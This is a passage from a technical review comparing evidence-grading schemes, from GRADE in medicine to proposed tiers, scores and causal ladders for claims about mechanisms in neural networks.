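In an earlier survey, 208 experts expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to stay stable, but only 71% or 76% did, depending on how the researchers defined a similar size. The experts expected no more than 33% of the lowest-grade estimates to stay stable, but 54% did even on the strictest definition. Gartlehner and colleagues also compared pairs of one stable and one unstable estimate. The stable estimate had the better grade in 56% to 58% of pairs, counting each tie as half, whereas guessing would give 50%.

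These figures are weaker evidence against GRADE than they appear. Only 17 dossiers received the top grade, so the result would have met the experts' expectation if two or three more estimates had remained stable. The sample also included only evidence that eventually earned a high grade, so it mostly left out treatments whose later trials contradicted the early ones. A low grade should be most useful as a warning in those cases.

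*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoids that selection. It compared 150 Cochrane reviews with later updates that included new data, and recorded how often the main result kept both its direction and statistical significance.

| Grade of the original review | Reviews | Direction and significance unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
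| Very low | 28 | 75% |

The top grade is informative, but the three below it are hard to tell apart. Effect sizes show much the same pattern. The typical estimate moved by a factor of 1.06 at the top grade and by 1.12 to 1.33 at the others. The 75% may partly reflect inconclusive results that stayed inconclusive, which count as unchanged. The share unchanged followed a clearer order when sorted by the number of problems raters had found, falling from 93% with none to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

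Djulbegovic and colleagues compared 207 pairs of original and updated reviews to see whether the grades themselves change. The odds of evidence moving from the lower two grades to the upper two were about twice the odds of it moving the other way. Some of this is expected whether or not the first grade was a good forecast, because new trials tend to strengthen a body of evidence. More troubling for GRADE, the effect estimates did not shift systematically with the grade. The average ratio between the original and updated estimates was 1.02 both when the grade rose and when it fell. But only 49 reviews in this comparison changed grade, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

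### Where does evidence about mechanisms belong?

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients died more often on these drugs than on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but doctors were wrong to infer that patients would therefore live longer.

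Cases like this explain why the Oxford levels put mechanism-based reasoning at the bottom. AAO-HNS, the American academy of ear, nose and throat surgeons, has adapted the levels for a guideline that puts such reasoning in the lowest of its numbered levels, along with case reports and reasoning from first principles.

Some philosophers reject this ranking. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that evidence of mechanisms complements evidence of correlation and is not inferior to it. A correlation may have a hidden cause, as the one between coffee and cancer did, and even a good trial covers only the patients who took part. Knowing how a treatment works helps with both problems. Tonelli and Williamson, in *Lopsided Skepticism*, add that the hierarchies have made doctors disproportionately sceptical of mechanisms.

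The heartbeat trial does not settle this dispute. It counts against predicting patients' outcomes from a mechanism alone, which Clarke and colleagues do not recommend, but it does not show that laboratory studies are poor evidence of how a drug works.

*Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) gives reviewers a way to grade evidence of mechanisms. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. For example, a drug and a receptor are entities, and the binding between them is an activity. For each specific hypothesis about a mechanism, reviewers consider which methods researchers used, how well they applied them, and whether the results are stable. Reviewers then combine these judgements into a rating for the general claim that some mechanism links the treatment to the outcome.

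### What carries over to neural networks

In medicine, a mechanism is usually evidence that a treatment works, whereas interpretability researchers want to establish the mechanism itself. Nobody doubts that GPT-2 small usually names the indirect object or that something inside it produces the answer, so Parkkinen and colleagues' general claim is true from the start. Their questions about specific hypotheses still apply in interpretability. Two studies that both switch off heads by averaging their outputs can share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an ablation and, say, a test on a new kind of sentence.

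GRADE's practice of rating each outcome separately also applies to interpretability. The paper on indirect object identification would need one rating for the claim that 26 heads reproduce the behaviour and others for the roles it assigns to them. But medical researchers can ask patients what difference matters to them, while interpretability has no agreed outcome or threshold. The 26-head circuit matches the model's correct answers far better than its mistakes. A rater interested in correct answers would therefore set a different target from one interested in reproducing the model's computation, and they would reach different grades, as with the pneumonia deaths.

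The rule about starting levels transfers least well to interpretability. Doctors randomise because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A researcher can easily run the same network on the same input thousands of times, with and without a component, so there are no two groups to balance. If every such experiment started at high, the starting level would do little more than separate probes from interventions.

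Interventions on networks go wrong in different ways. The remaining attention heads may compensate for the ones the researcher removed, or the replacement values may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. The closest GRADE category is indirectness, because the researcher wants to know about the intact network but has studied an altered one.

GRADE's starting levels rest on the idea that a study design deserves trust to the extent that it rules out other explanations, and that idea could carry over to mechanistic interpretability. GRADE makes exceptions to the levels on this basis. Guyatt and colleagues accept a study of 97,000 colonoscopies with no comparison group as high-certainty evidence about bleeding and perforation, because these hardly ever happen without the procedure.

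The reasons for raising a rating also need care in interpretability. A relative risk of 5 impresses doctors because they have some idea how large an effect hidden differences between groups can produce. Interpretability researchers often lack such a baseline, so a large effect can mislead them, as it did before Wang and Veitch compared chosen attention heads with random ones. A dose-response gradient is weaker evidence there too, because a network's output usually changes smoothly as a researcher strengthens any direction that affects it.

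Inconsistency and publication bias, two of the reasons for lowering a rating, can only be assessed with more studies than most interpretability claims have. Medicine also has trial registers. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the regulator judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or doubtful, of which 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. Guyatt and colleagues can give these numbers because the regulator's list of trials did not depend on what journals published. Interpretability has no comparable list of circuits that researchers looked for and failed to find.

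Testing whether grades for interpretability claims predict anything could be easier than it is in medicine. Cochrane's reviewers wait years for new trials, whereas anyone can rerun an experiment on a public model, as Zhang and colleagues did with the indirect object circuit. Researchers can also build small networks whose mechanism they have chosen, which would let them check whether claims with high grades are true, something no one can do directly for a drug.

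## What grades have been proposed for claims about mechanisms in neural networks?

The most detailed grading scheme for claims about mechanisms in neural networks is Mechanistic Validity, a documentation website that places each claim on a five-step scale. The site lists no author, institution or accompanying paper, and its overview of the scheme's structure is dated 16 May 2026. The developers sort existing experiments, such as ablation and activation patching, by what each can support, and propose no new ones. They have graded 13 well-known claims themselves. There is no sign that anyone outside the project has used the scheme, so it remains an untested proposal, but its rules are specific enough for readers to check the grades against them.

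### Five kinds of validity

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* describes a scheme for claims of the form "component C carries out computation T in model M". The scheme takes four kinds of validity from the literature on experimental design in the social sciences, adds a fifth, interpretive validity, and divides the five into 27 criteria.

| Kind of validity | Question | Examples of criteria |
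|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing named in the claim a coherent concept? | Falsifiability, minimality, agreement between different methods |
| Measurement | Is the measuring instrument trustworthy? | Reliability, separation from a baseline, calibration |
| Internal | Does the evidence show that the component does the computation? | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency, control of confounds |
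| External | Does the result hold beyond the conditions tested? | Size of the effect, robustness to new prompts, other architectures |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the story the authors tell? | Match between evidence and level of description, exclusion of alternatives, honest scope |

Separating these kinds of validity makes it easier to see how to repair a weak claim. For example, researchers can test whether a direction in the activations carries a variable by swapping the activity along that direction between two inputs and counting how often the output changes as predicted. A success rate of 0.48 is weak evidence if a random direction scores 0.44, and more swaps along the same direction would not solve this measurement problem. If a circuit does well on the first four kinds of validity but its discoverers have given it too grand a name, they only need to choose a more modest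 one.

Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* puts construct validity first, because researchers can't test a claim about something they have defined only as "whatever our search found".

### The five tiers

Every claim in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* starts at the bottom, unlike randomised trials in GRADE, on which the scheme is partly modelled. To reach a tier, a claim must meet every requirement in that tier's row and in the rows above it.

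| Tier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined entity, a falsifiable prediction and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Disrupting the components changes the behaviour more than disrupting equally many random ones; the effect is large enough to matter; the authors state their level of description |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The components reproduce the behaviour by themselves, within a stated tolerance; ablating them harms this behaviour much more than others; the result holds across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds; the measurement is reliable; the authors compare it with a published value |
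| 4. Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism; different search procedures find overlapping circuits; the mechanism appears in two new sets of prompts or two model sizes; at least two of three or more testable predictions have come true, under different methods |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | All five kinds of validity pass; the function of every component is known; a new quantitative prediction, stated in advance, has come true; researchers have found where the mechanism stops working; the account covers a representative sample of inputs |

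The step to tier 4 takes more than repetition. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, a second round of patching with different settings is only a replication, since both rounds could share a fault. The developers measure the overlap between two circuits, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

J = (components in both A and B) ÷ (components in A or B or both)

If two methods each find 20 heads and 15 are the same, J is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. The developers' pass mark is 0.5.

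A claim can rise no higher than its weakest kind of validity allows:

highest possible tier = min(construct, measurement, internal, external and interpretive ceilings)

For example, a claim with excellent interventions but an unreliable measuring instrument stays at Proposed. A claim gets no credit for meeting most of a tier's conditions, because the developers allow no positions between tiers. New evidence can also move a claim to a lower tier.

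Two verdicts sit outside the order. A claim is Underdetermined if the evidence fits two or more accounts about equally well. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence given account 1) ÷ P(evidence given account 2)

and when the two probabilities are nearly equal, the evidence leaves the odds where they were. The developers' example is the docstring circuit, which may bind variables or may just copy words by position.

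A claim is Disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page distinguishes three ways this can happen: a prediction fails, the result turns out to be an artefact of the method, or the thing named does not exist separately, like a "bias circuit" that nobody can tell apart from the model's ordinary knowledge of gender. The verdict can apply to part of a claim. For the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, Mechanistic Validity counts sufficiency as disconfirmed under one type of ablation, but not necessity.

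A verdict includes the tier, a tag for the level of description, the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap before the next tier, and the scope. For the IOI circuit, a short version might read: "Causally suggestive (implementational). Strongest: necessity. Weakest: specificity, untested. Next: compare the damage to IOI with the damage to other language tasks. Scope: GPT-2 small, IOI templates." The tag "implementational" means that the claim is about which components matter, while a claim about the procedure they follow would be tagged "algorithmic".

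### Moving a noun feature up a tier

The developers illustrate the first step with a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in GPT-2 small. The feature's direction is close to the one a probe finds for nouns, the words that activate it most are mainly nouns, and it is more active when the model is more confident on grammatical tasks. This evidence is all correlational, so the claim that the feature represents nouns is graded Proposed. The feature could instead represent something correlated with being a noun, such as word frequency.

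For the claim to reach tier 2, researchers would remove the feature's contribution and check whether the model gets worse at a task that depends on nouns. They would also remove a random feature for comparison. If removing the original feature lowered the model's accuracy by ten points and removing the random one lowered it by nine, the claim would stay at tier 1.

In the example, the developers also require a "noun-specific" change in behaviour, but the table does not make specificity a minimum condition until tier 3. A feature whose removal damaged the model's handling of verbs as much as nouns would therefore pass under the table but fail under the example.

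By the same rules, the claim that the "cryptographic keys" feature causes GPT-2 small's failures on door keys would be graded Disconfirmed, at least at the layer tested, because removing the feature did not help.

### Why induction heads rank high

An induction head continues repeated text. If "Kofi Annan" appears early in a document and the model reads "Kofi" again, the head attends to "Annan" and raises its logit. The induction head relies on a previous token head, which has already marked "Annan" as the token that comes after "Kofi".

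In Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads, the developers list six predictions and count all six as confirmed:

- the head's weights copy the token it attends to;
- on repeated sequences, it attends to the token after the earlier occurrence;
- it works together with a previous token head;
- removing it harms the prediction of repeated text more than other text;
- such heads appear abruptly during training;
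- they appear in several families of models.

The evidence for induction heads comes from different kinds of observation, including patching experiments, a copying pattern in the weights, and an abrupt change during training. If patching were found to distort the network, the other two findings would still hold. The developers therefore place induction heads in tier 4, the highest tier they give any mechanism in a real language model.

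The grades are too generous on at least one criterion, minimality. The induction mechanism passes because it needs "exactly two components", but *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that induction heads in a small model also use information from various other paths.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes two meanings of "induction head". One is defined by the mechanism and applies to toy language models, while the other is defined by what the head does and is used for larger models. The author, an interpretability researcher, has met many people who wrongly believe that the mechanism in larger models is known. The developers give one grade to a claim covering models from two layers up to the size of GPT-3, although the evidence about the mechanism is much stronger for the smaller ones.

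### Why a toy model reaches the top

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task in 2023 and worked out its method. The network turns each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, for several frequencies w. It then combines the two numbers using identities from trigonometry such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

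and reads the answer off the result.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this network records a pass on nearly every criterion. The waves are visible in the weight matrices, removing one frequency harms only the sums that rely on it, and networks trained from different random seeds learn the same kind of algorithm. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* adds that a prediction was confirmed, namely that the model's confidence should rise and fall periodically, and that the mechanism fails on multiplication, which is a limit on its scope. The developers write that the algorithm accounts for 100% of the model's computation, but they cite nothing for that figure.

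The network passes some of these criteria too easily. It does only one task, so an ablation cannot damage any other, and the developers themselves mark its pass on specificity as "trivial". It also has few spare pathways that could compensate for a removed part. The only other claim in the top tier, about superposition (packing more features into a network than it has dimensions), also concerns toy models. Placement in the top tier therefore currently depends partly on how simple the network is.

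The words "within scope" are meant to deal with this. A Validated claim about modular addition covers one small network and one kind of sum, not whether GPT-2 adds numbers the same way. But readers can easily miss that qualification when someone quotes only the grade. The same scale puts the IOI circuit three tiers lower, even though explaining 26 heads in a language model is much harder.

### Do the grades follow the rules?

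The developers place several claims, and even two of the tiers, differently on different pages.

| Item | Placement on one page | Placement on another |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than circuit | Tier 3 | Tier 2, "approaching" tier 3 |
| Copy suppression | Tier 3 | Tier 2, "approaching" tier 3 |
| Docstring circuit | Underdetermined | Tier 2 |
| Modular addition | Tier 5 | No published paper has reached tier 5 |
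| The Triangulated tier | Above Mechanistically supported | Below Mechanistically supported |

The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* lists it as a typical member of that tier, which requires sufficiency, specificity, consistency and measurement reliability. However, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit finds only partial evidence of the first three and no report of measurement reliability.

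The claim about copy suppression comes closer. It concerns attention heads that stop the model from wrongly repeating a token that has already appeared. Removing these heads causes more wrong repetitions and little other damage, so Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the heads passes them on specificity. But sufficiency and consistency are again partial, and reliability is again unreported. Under the developers' own rules, both claims belong in tier 2, and neither can be "approaching" tier 3.

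The developers had good reason to want an in-between grade. Of the 13 claims in Mechanistic Validity's list of case studies, three are in tier 1, seven in tier 2, none in tier 3, one in tier 4 and two in tier 5. A claim must meet every condition for tier 3, so one that lacks a single condition gets the same grade as one that lacks them all. Tier 2 therefore includes both copy suppression and the fact-editing method ROME, which the developers describe as a strong intervention with a weak mechanistic story. Most claims about real language models fall in this part of the scale, where the tiers distinguish least between claims.

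Mechanistic Validity also treats missing information inconsistently. It requires calibration for tier 3, but induction heads have only partial evidence of it. Its *Verdict Anatomy* requires all five internal criteria for tier 4, but nobody has systematically tested induction heads for one of them, control of confounds. Applied strictly, these rules would put induction heads in tier 2 alongside the IOI circuit. Mechanistic Validity excuses the untested criterion as "a reporting gap, not an evidence gap", but the same reasoning could excuse the missing confidence intervals for the greater-than circuit.

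The sample verdicts contain mistakes as well. One on the tier 3 page describes three name mover heads as necessary and sufficient for name-moving in the IOI task, with 87% recovery. That percentage belongs to the whole 26-head circuit, and the three heads are hardly necessary, because backup heads can replace them. The sample may only be meant to show the format, but the page doesn't mark its numbers as invented. Mechanistic Validity's *B — How to Write a Verdict Statement* gives an MLP layer a provisional tier 2, which is defined by the result of an ablation, although nobody has ablated that layer.

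Some of these contradictions probably come from older drafts. Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site*, for example, still lists four kinds of validity for auditors to check. The developers could fix most of the contradictions quickly, but the thresholds are a harder problem. Besides the 0.5 for overlap, the developers ask for at least 70% recovery as evidence of sufficiency. In their conditions for leaving tier 2, they also suggest that damage to the target behaviour should exceed damage to others by a selectivity index of more than 10. They offer no evidence that claims above these thresholds hold up better in later studies than claims below them. Barez and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the thresholds in their own evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration.

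Researchers can check tests of circuit claims on networks whose mechanisms are already known. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* used statistical tests to check whether each of six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit and whether the circuit was minimal. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met these criteria, so the tests can identify a real circuit. Circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Setting a threshold would also require testing circuits known to be wrong, to see how often they pass.

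### Letter grades from a score

Lan and colleagues sketch a grading system in an appendix to their paper on auditing. It would score how minimal a circuit is on a scale from 0 to 1, then convert the score into a letter from A to E.

Researchers can measure or decide the inputs: which connections belong to the circuit, whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, how large it is, and how much performance drops when they remove each connection. From these, the system infers how critical each connection is, how safely researchers could remove it, and how close the circuit is to minimal.

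The inference uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true and each rule has a weight. Suppose one rule is "if a connection is in the circuit and performance drops without it, the connection is critical". Say the first condition has the value 1 and the second 0.3. The usual way to combine them is

max(0, 1 + 0.3 − 1) = 0.3

If the system rated the connection only 0.1 critical, it would break the rule by 0.2. The software chooses the ratings that minimize the weighted total of such violations over all rules and connections. It can also learn the weights from data.

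Lan and colleagues list cut-offs for the minimality score, from 0.95 and 0.90 down to 0.70 and 0.60, and letter grades from A and A− down to D and E. They don't say which cut-off corresponds to which letter, write out the rules, or grade a real circuit. Learning sensible weights would require many circuits whose minimality is already known. InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, might supply some.

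The larger limitation is that minimality is only one property of a good explanation. The 26-head IOI circuit is a better account of the model than the 13-head version, but it would probably get a lower letter grade because its backup heads are barely needed.

In another appendix, Lan and colleagues try something closer to a verdict. They have a language model check a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit satisfied eight, but it lacked evidence from several random seeds and did not explore what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal. An author can use this checklist to decide what to do next, which a letter grade would not allow. But the language model is given only the explanation, so it can't check whether the experiments were done properly.

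### A tier or a number?

Mechanistic Validity rejects single overall scores. Its *Design Principles* compares a circuit with strong internal validity and no external validity to one with moderate internal validity that researchers have tested in two model families. Both could receive the same score, although the first needs testing elsewhere and the second needs better interventions. Mechanistic Validity also argues that a score such as 0.73 implies more precision than the evidence supports, and that authors could raise it by adding more evidence of one kind.

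An imaginary audit by Lan and colleagues is a good argument for the weakest-link rule. In it, researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors find the prompts and baselines sound and reproduce the main plots, but they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect. The central claim fails, even though an average over all the checks would still have been high.

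This is an objection to averaging scores more than to using numbers. A scoring system could take the lowest of several scores instead of averaging them, or include a rule that an unsuitable metric invalidates everything that depends on it.

Scores also have two advantages. They register partial progress, so a claim that meets four of the five conditions for tier 3 would score higher than one that meets none. They are also easier to keep up to date. Lan and colleagues propose a map of which claims depend on which others. If an assumption proved false, the system would lower the score of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. After Hase and colleagues' results on editing, for instance, it could have flagged later papers that used successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored. Written verdicts have to be revised by hand, and Mechanistic Validity has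 conflicting pages because nobody revised them.

The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Lan and colleagues intend their scores as suggestions for people to check, and they don't intend their proposed reviewing platform to score whole papers. Mechanistic Validity still reduces five judgements to one tier. A reader who sees only "Causally suggestive" can't tell copy suppression from ROME, just as a reader who sees only a B can't tell which test went badly. To prevent this, Mechanistic Validity requires authors to include in the verdict a list of whatever they have not addressed.

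Other researchers propose tests without grades. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out formal axioms that a description must satisfy to count as an approximate, part-by-part account of what a network computes. The paper applies them to the modular addition network and to a transformer trained on a logic problem, both small models with a single task. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, check it on models they have not yet examined, and then intervene. A failed prediction is harder to explain away than a low grade, but passing the test does not show how much remains unknown.

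For now, the written verdict is more useful than the score. Nobody has the data to decide how much a missing specificity test should count against good evidence of necessity, so any weights would be guesses that readers couldn't see in the score. A reviewer can identify the weakest evidence and the next experiment in a written verdict without using weights, and a reader who disagrees can see which line to dispute.

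## What does each kind of experiment entitle an author to say?

A grade for a whole claim depends on how the grader interprets each experiment behind it. Several schemes from 2026 focus on this interpretation, ranking or sorting kinds of evidence so that authors can match their wording to what they did. The schemes disagree even on basic questions, such as what an ablation shows.

### Three rungs and a refusal

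Joshi and colleagues audited the wording of claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, on which evidence from one rung cannot justify a claim on a higher one. They illustrate this rule with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Here, y denotes whether the model refuses, and h denotes its activations at one layer.

On the rung of association, researchers only observe the model and ask whether the activations help to predict refusal:

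p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a layer's activations predict refusal, an author may write that refusal is decodable from that layer. The author may not write that the model represents or computes refusal there, because an earlier layer could hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

On the rung of intervention, researchers overwrite the activations with values h′ of their choosing, let the rest of the model run, and compare the refusal rate with the normal one:

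p(y | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the researchers set, rather than one that occurred on its own. If they find a difference, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would be the same on new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

Questions on the counterfactual rung are about a single run. For example, given that the model complied with jailbreak x₀, would it have refused if its activations had been h′?

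y(x₀; h ← h′) = refusal

A positive answer supports a claim about that run. Extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions about how the model works.

### Is the top rung really out of reach?

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual evidence exceptionally hard to get. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks what it would have said if its layer 5 activations had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer from the observed run what else determined the answer, then change the activations, then recompute the output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims phrased in counterfactual language.

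This seems too strict for claims about activations. Nobody can know how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because too much about the patient is unknown. But a researcher running a network has the prompt, the weights and every activation, and can fix any random choice of tokens. By patching layer 5 and reading the output, the researcher can see what that run would have produced with the patch.

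When an experiment swaps activations between two prompts to test a claim about a concept such as location, the activations probably differ in other ways too. The swap therefore does not show what the model would have said if only its information about location had been different.

Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this objection by listing as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. They also draw the boundary between the second and third rungs in two places. Their codebook puts one kind of interchange intervention, which swaps part of the activations between two inputs, on the second rung, but their checklist for authors puts interchange interventions on the third.

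### Testing a ladder on attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether passing the usual tests means that an attention head carries a computation. Quirke, who is also one of the authors of the auditing paper by Lan and colleagues, put four questions to each head or set of heads:

- Necessity: does zeroing it damage one kind of task more than others?
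- Decodability: can a simple classifier read the task from its activity?
- Ablation reversal: after zeroing it, does restoring its original activity on the same prompt repair the damage?
- Cross-prompt transfer: if its activity comes from a prompt that asks for one computation, does the model perform that computation on a prompt that asks for another?

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Each kind had 25 prompts. Quirke ran the transfer test with its full set of controls on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, covering every model and every kind of task.

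The controls are the most useful part of the design. In one, the source prompt requires the same computation as the target, so there is no new computation to transfer. In another, the two prompts have the same answer but require different computations. A third patches the target with its own activity, which should change nothing. Quirke counted a transfer as successful only if it beat the matched controls and changed the model's top-ranked answer.

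Zeroing the five selected heads in Qwen looked promising on clock-time problems. It lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less probable, and did at most 0.486 nats of damage on any other kind of task. Quirke then zeroed the leading head by itself. Restoring its activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, but restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. When all five heads were zeroed, restoring their activity during the prompt repaired 72%.

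Quirke next moved the leading head's activity from a problem that adds hours into one that subtracts them. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209. This increase alone does not show that the head transferred addition, because the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.338 when both problems used the same operation, and impossible answers also became more likely. The head had carried over the general content of the source prompt and nothing specific to addition.

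Other heads failed in different ways:

| Model and task | Head (layer.number) | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 | A matched control rose by more |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
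| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 | A matched control had a similar effect |

No head that Quirke tested passed all four tests. Decodability was also a poor guide. Simple classifiers identified the task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but they did at least as well on randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

### What the failed transfers do and don't rule out

Quirke does not claim that portable computations are absent from these models. Quirke tested whether the method could detect one by adding a known "function vector", an activation pattern that stands for a task, to Qwen prompts that left the task open. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the transfer tests required overriding an explicit request.

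Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times on addition and subtraction. In one of the three runs, the network formed a compact internal state for the requested operation, and changing that state raised the rate of overriding the request from 4% to 94%. The best random change of the same size reached 33%. Overriding is therefore possible in principle, but the state was in the residual stream, not an attention head, so the main experiment has no positive control in attention heads. The main experiment also leaves out MLPs, and Quirke reports no formal confidence intervals for its attention-head transfers.

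A separate experiment gives a firmer negative result for Qwen. In problems such as (a ± b) × c, Quirke found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished the inner plus from the inner minus. Adding that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true rate is probably below 11%, less than the 30% effect Quirke had decided in advance to look for. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c.

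The transfer test also evaluates a stronger claim than many authors make. A head can help solve clock problems without carrying an instruction to add that works in other prompts. Head 0.0 is in Qwen's first layer, where heads have access to little besides the tokens themselves, so its activity unsurprisingly reflects the source prompt's wording. Failing the test is evidence against the claim that the head selects the operation, but not against the claim that the model uses the head to solve clock problems.

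### Causal relevance is not causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction the centre of a more general scheme, based on similar problems in neuroscience. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, then give five principles:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
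- Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
- Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
- Distinguish the roles of separate components from the way they work together.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of object in that light.

The third principle is that the measured effect of an intervention can combine what a component did with how the rest of the system reacted. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but it recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden loss disrupts other regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would overstate the silenced region's role in singing. In neural networks, ablating an attention head can instead understate its role, because later components may compensate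 for the loss, and by different amounts on different inputs.

Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay much the same. Quirke's transfer test fits this description. If a head selects addition, transferring its activity from an addition problem to a subtraction problem should push the answer towards the sum, while transferring its activity from another subtraction problem should not.

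An example from mice shows why roles alone are not enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side can therefore sustain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

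Hu and colleagues set no pass marks and no fixed order. A study may address only some of the principles and return to them later. This flexibility makes the scheme more realistic than a ladder of fixed steps but harder to apply, because two reviewers could agree on all five principles and still disagree about whether a paper had established a role.

### A ladder that limits the wording

A scheme from neuroimaging is much easier to enforce. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents analyse brain scans under rules that human researchers set. In extended automated studies, the level of evidence limits how strongly the agent may word its conclusion.

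| Level | Evidence | Strongest wording allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The necessary data and tools exist | The analysis is feasible |
| 1 | An effect appears in a first test | Exploratory signal |
| 2 | The effect survives changes of method | Result that holds under stated conditions |
| 3 | Controls rule out basic errors, such as test data leaking into training | Validated internal result |
| 4 | The effect appears in new people, sites or datasets | Stronger claim that the result generalises |
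| 5 | A review has matched the final wording to the evidence | Accepted or qualified claim |

The top level is odd because it describes a check on the text rather than a stronger kind of evidence. The other levels measure how thoroughly researchers have tested a result, which Pearl's rungs do not capture. Patching one component on one template and patching it on a hundred templates in five models both give rung 2 evidence, but they warrant different wording.

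Chen and colleagues deal with causal language separately. The platform blocks an agent from presenting an association as a causal mechanism or a well-controlled prediction as a mechanistic explanation. More data of the same kind does not lift these limits. An interpretability version would need both parts. A probe that works in ten models would justify a broad claim that a property is decodable, but not a claim that the models use it.

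Such a cap works only if someone has judged the evidence correctly. One study on the platform tested the hypothesis that people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. The AI agent counted any statistically significant result as support, even if the difference was in the opposite direction. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by inspecting the code and outputs. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis: every one that used either of two connectivity measures, and none that used the other two.

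Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of effects. In a later trial, the review accepted none of 16 invalid analyses. But they had assembled these test cases themselves after finding the error, so the trial is weak evidence that the review would catch mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

### Does an ablation show that a component is necessary?

Joshi and colleagues say that patching shows sufficiency and that necessity belongs on the counterfactual rung. In their codebook, an author who ablates a component and calls it "necessary" has overclaimed by one rung. Quirke treats the inference from ablation to necessity as the starting point, as does Mechanistic Validity, whose second tier presents evidence of necessity as the step from correlation to causation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously suggests that ablation indicates necessity only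 on the inputs tested.

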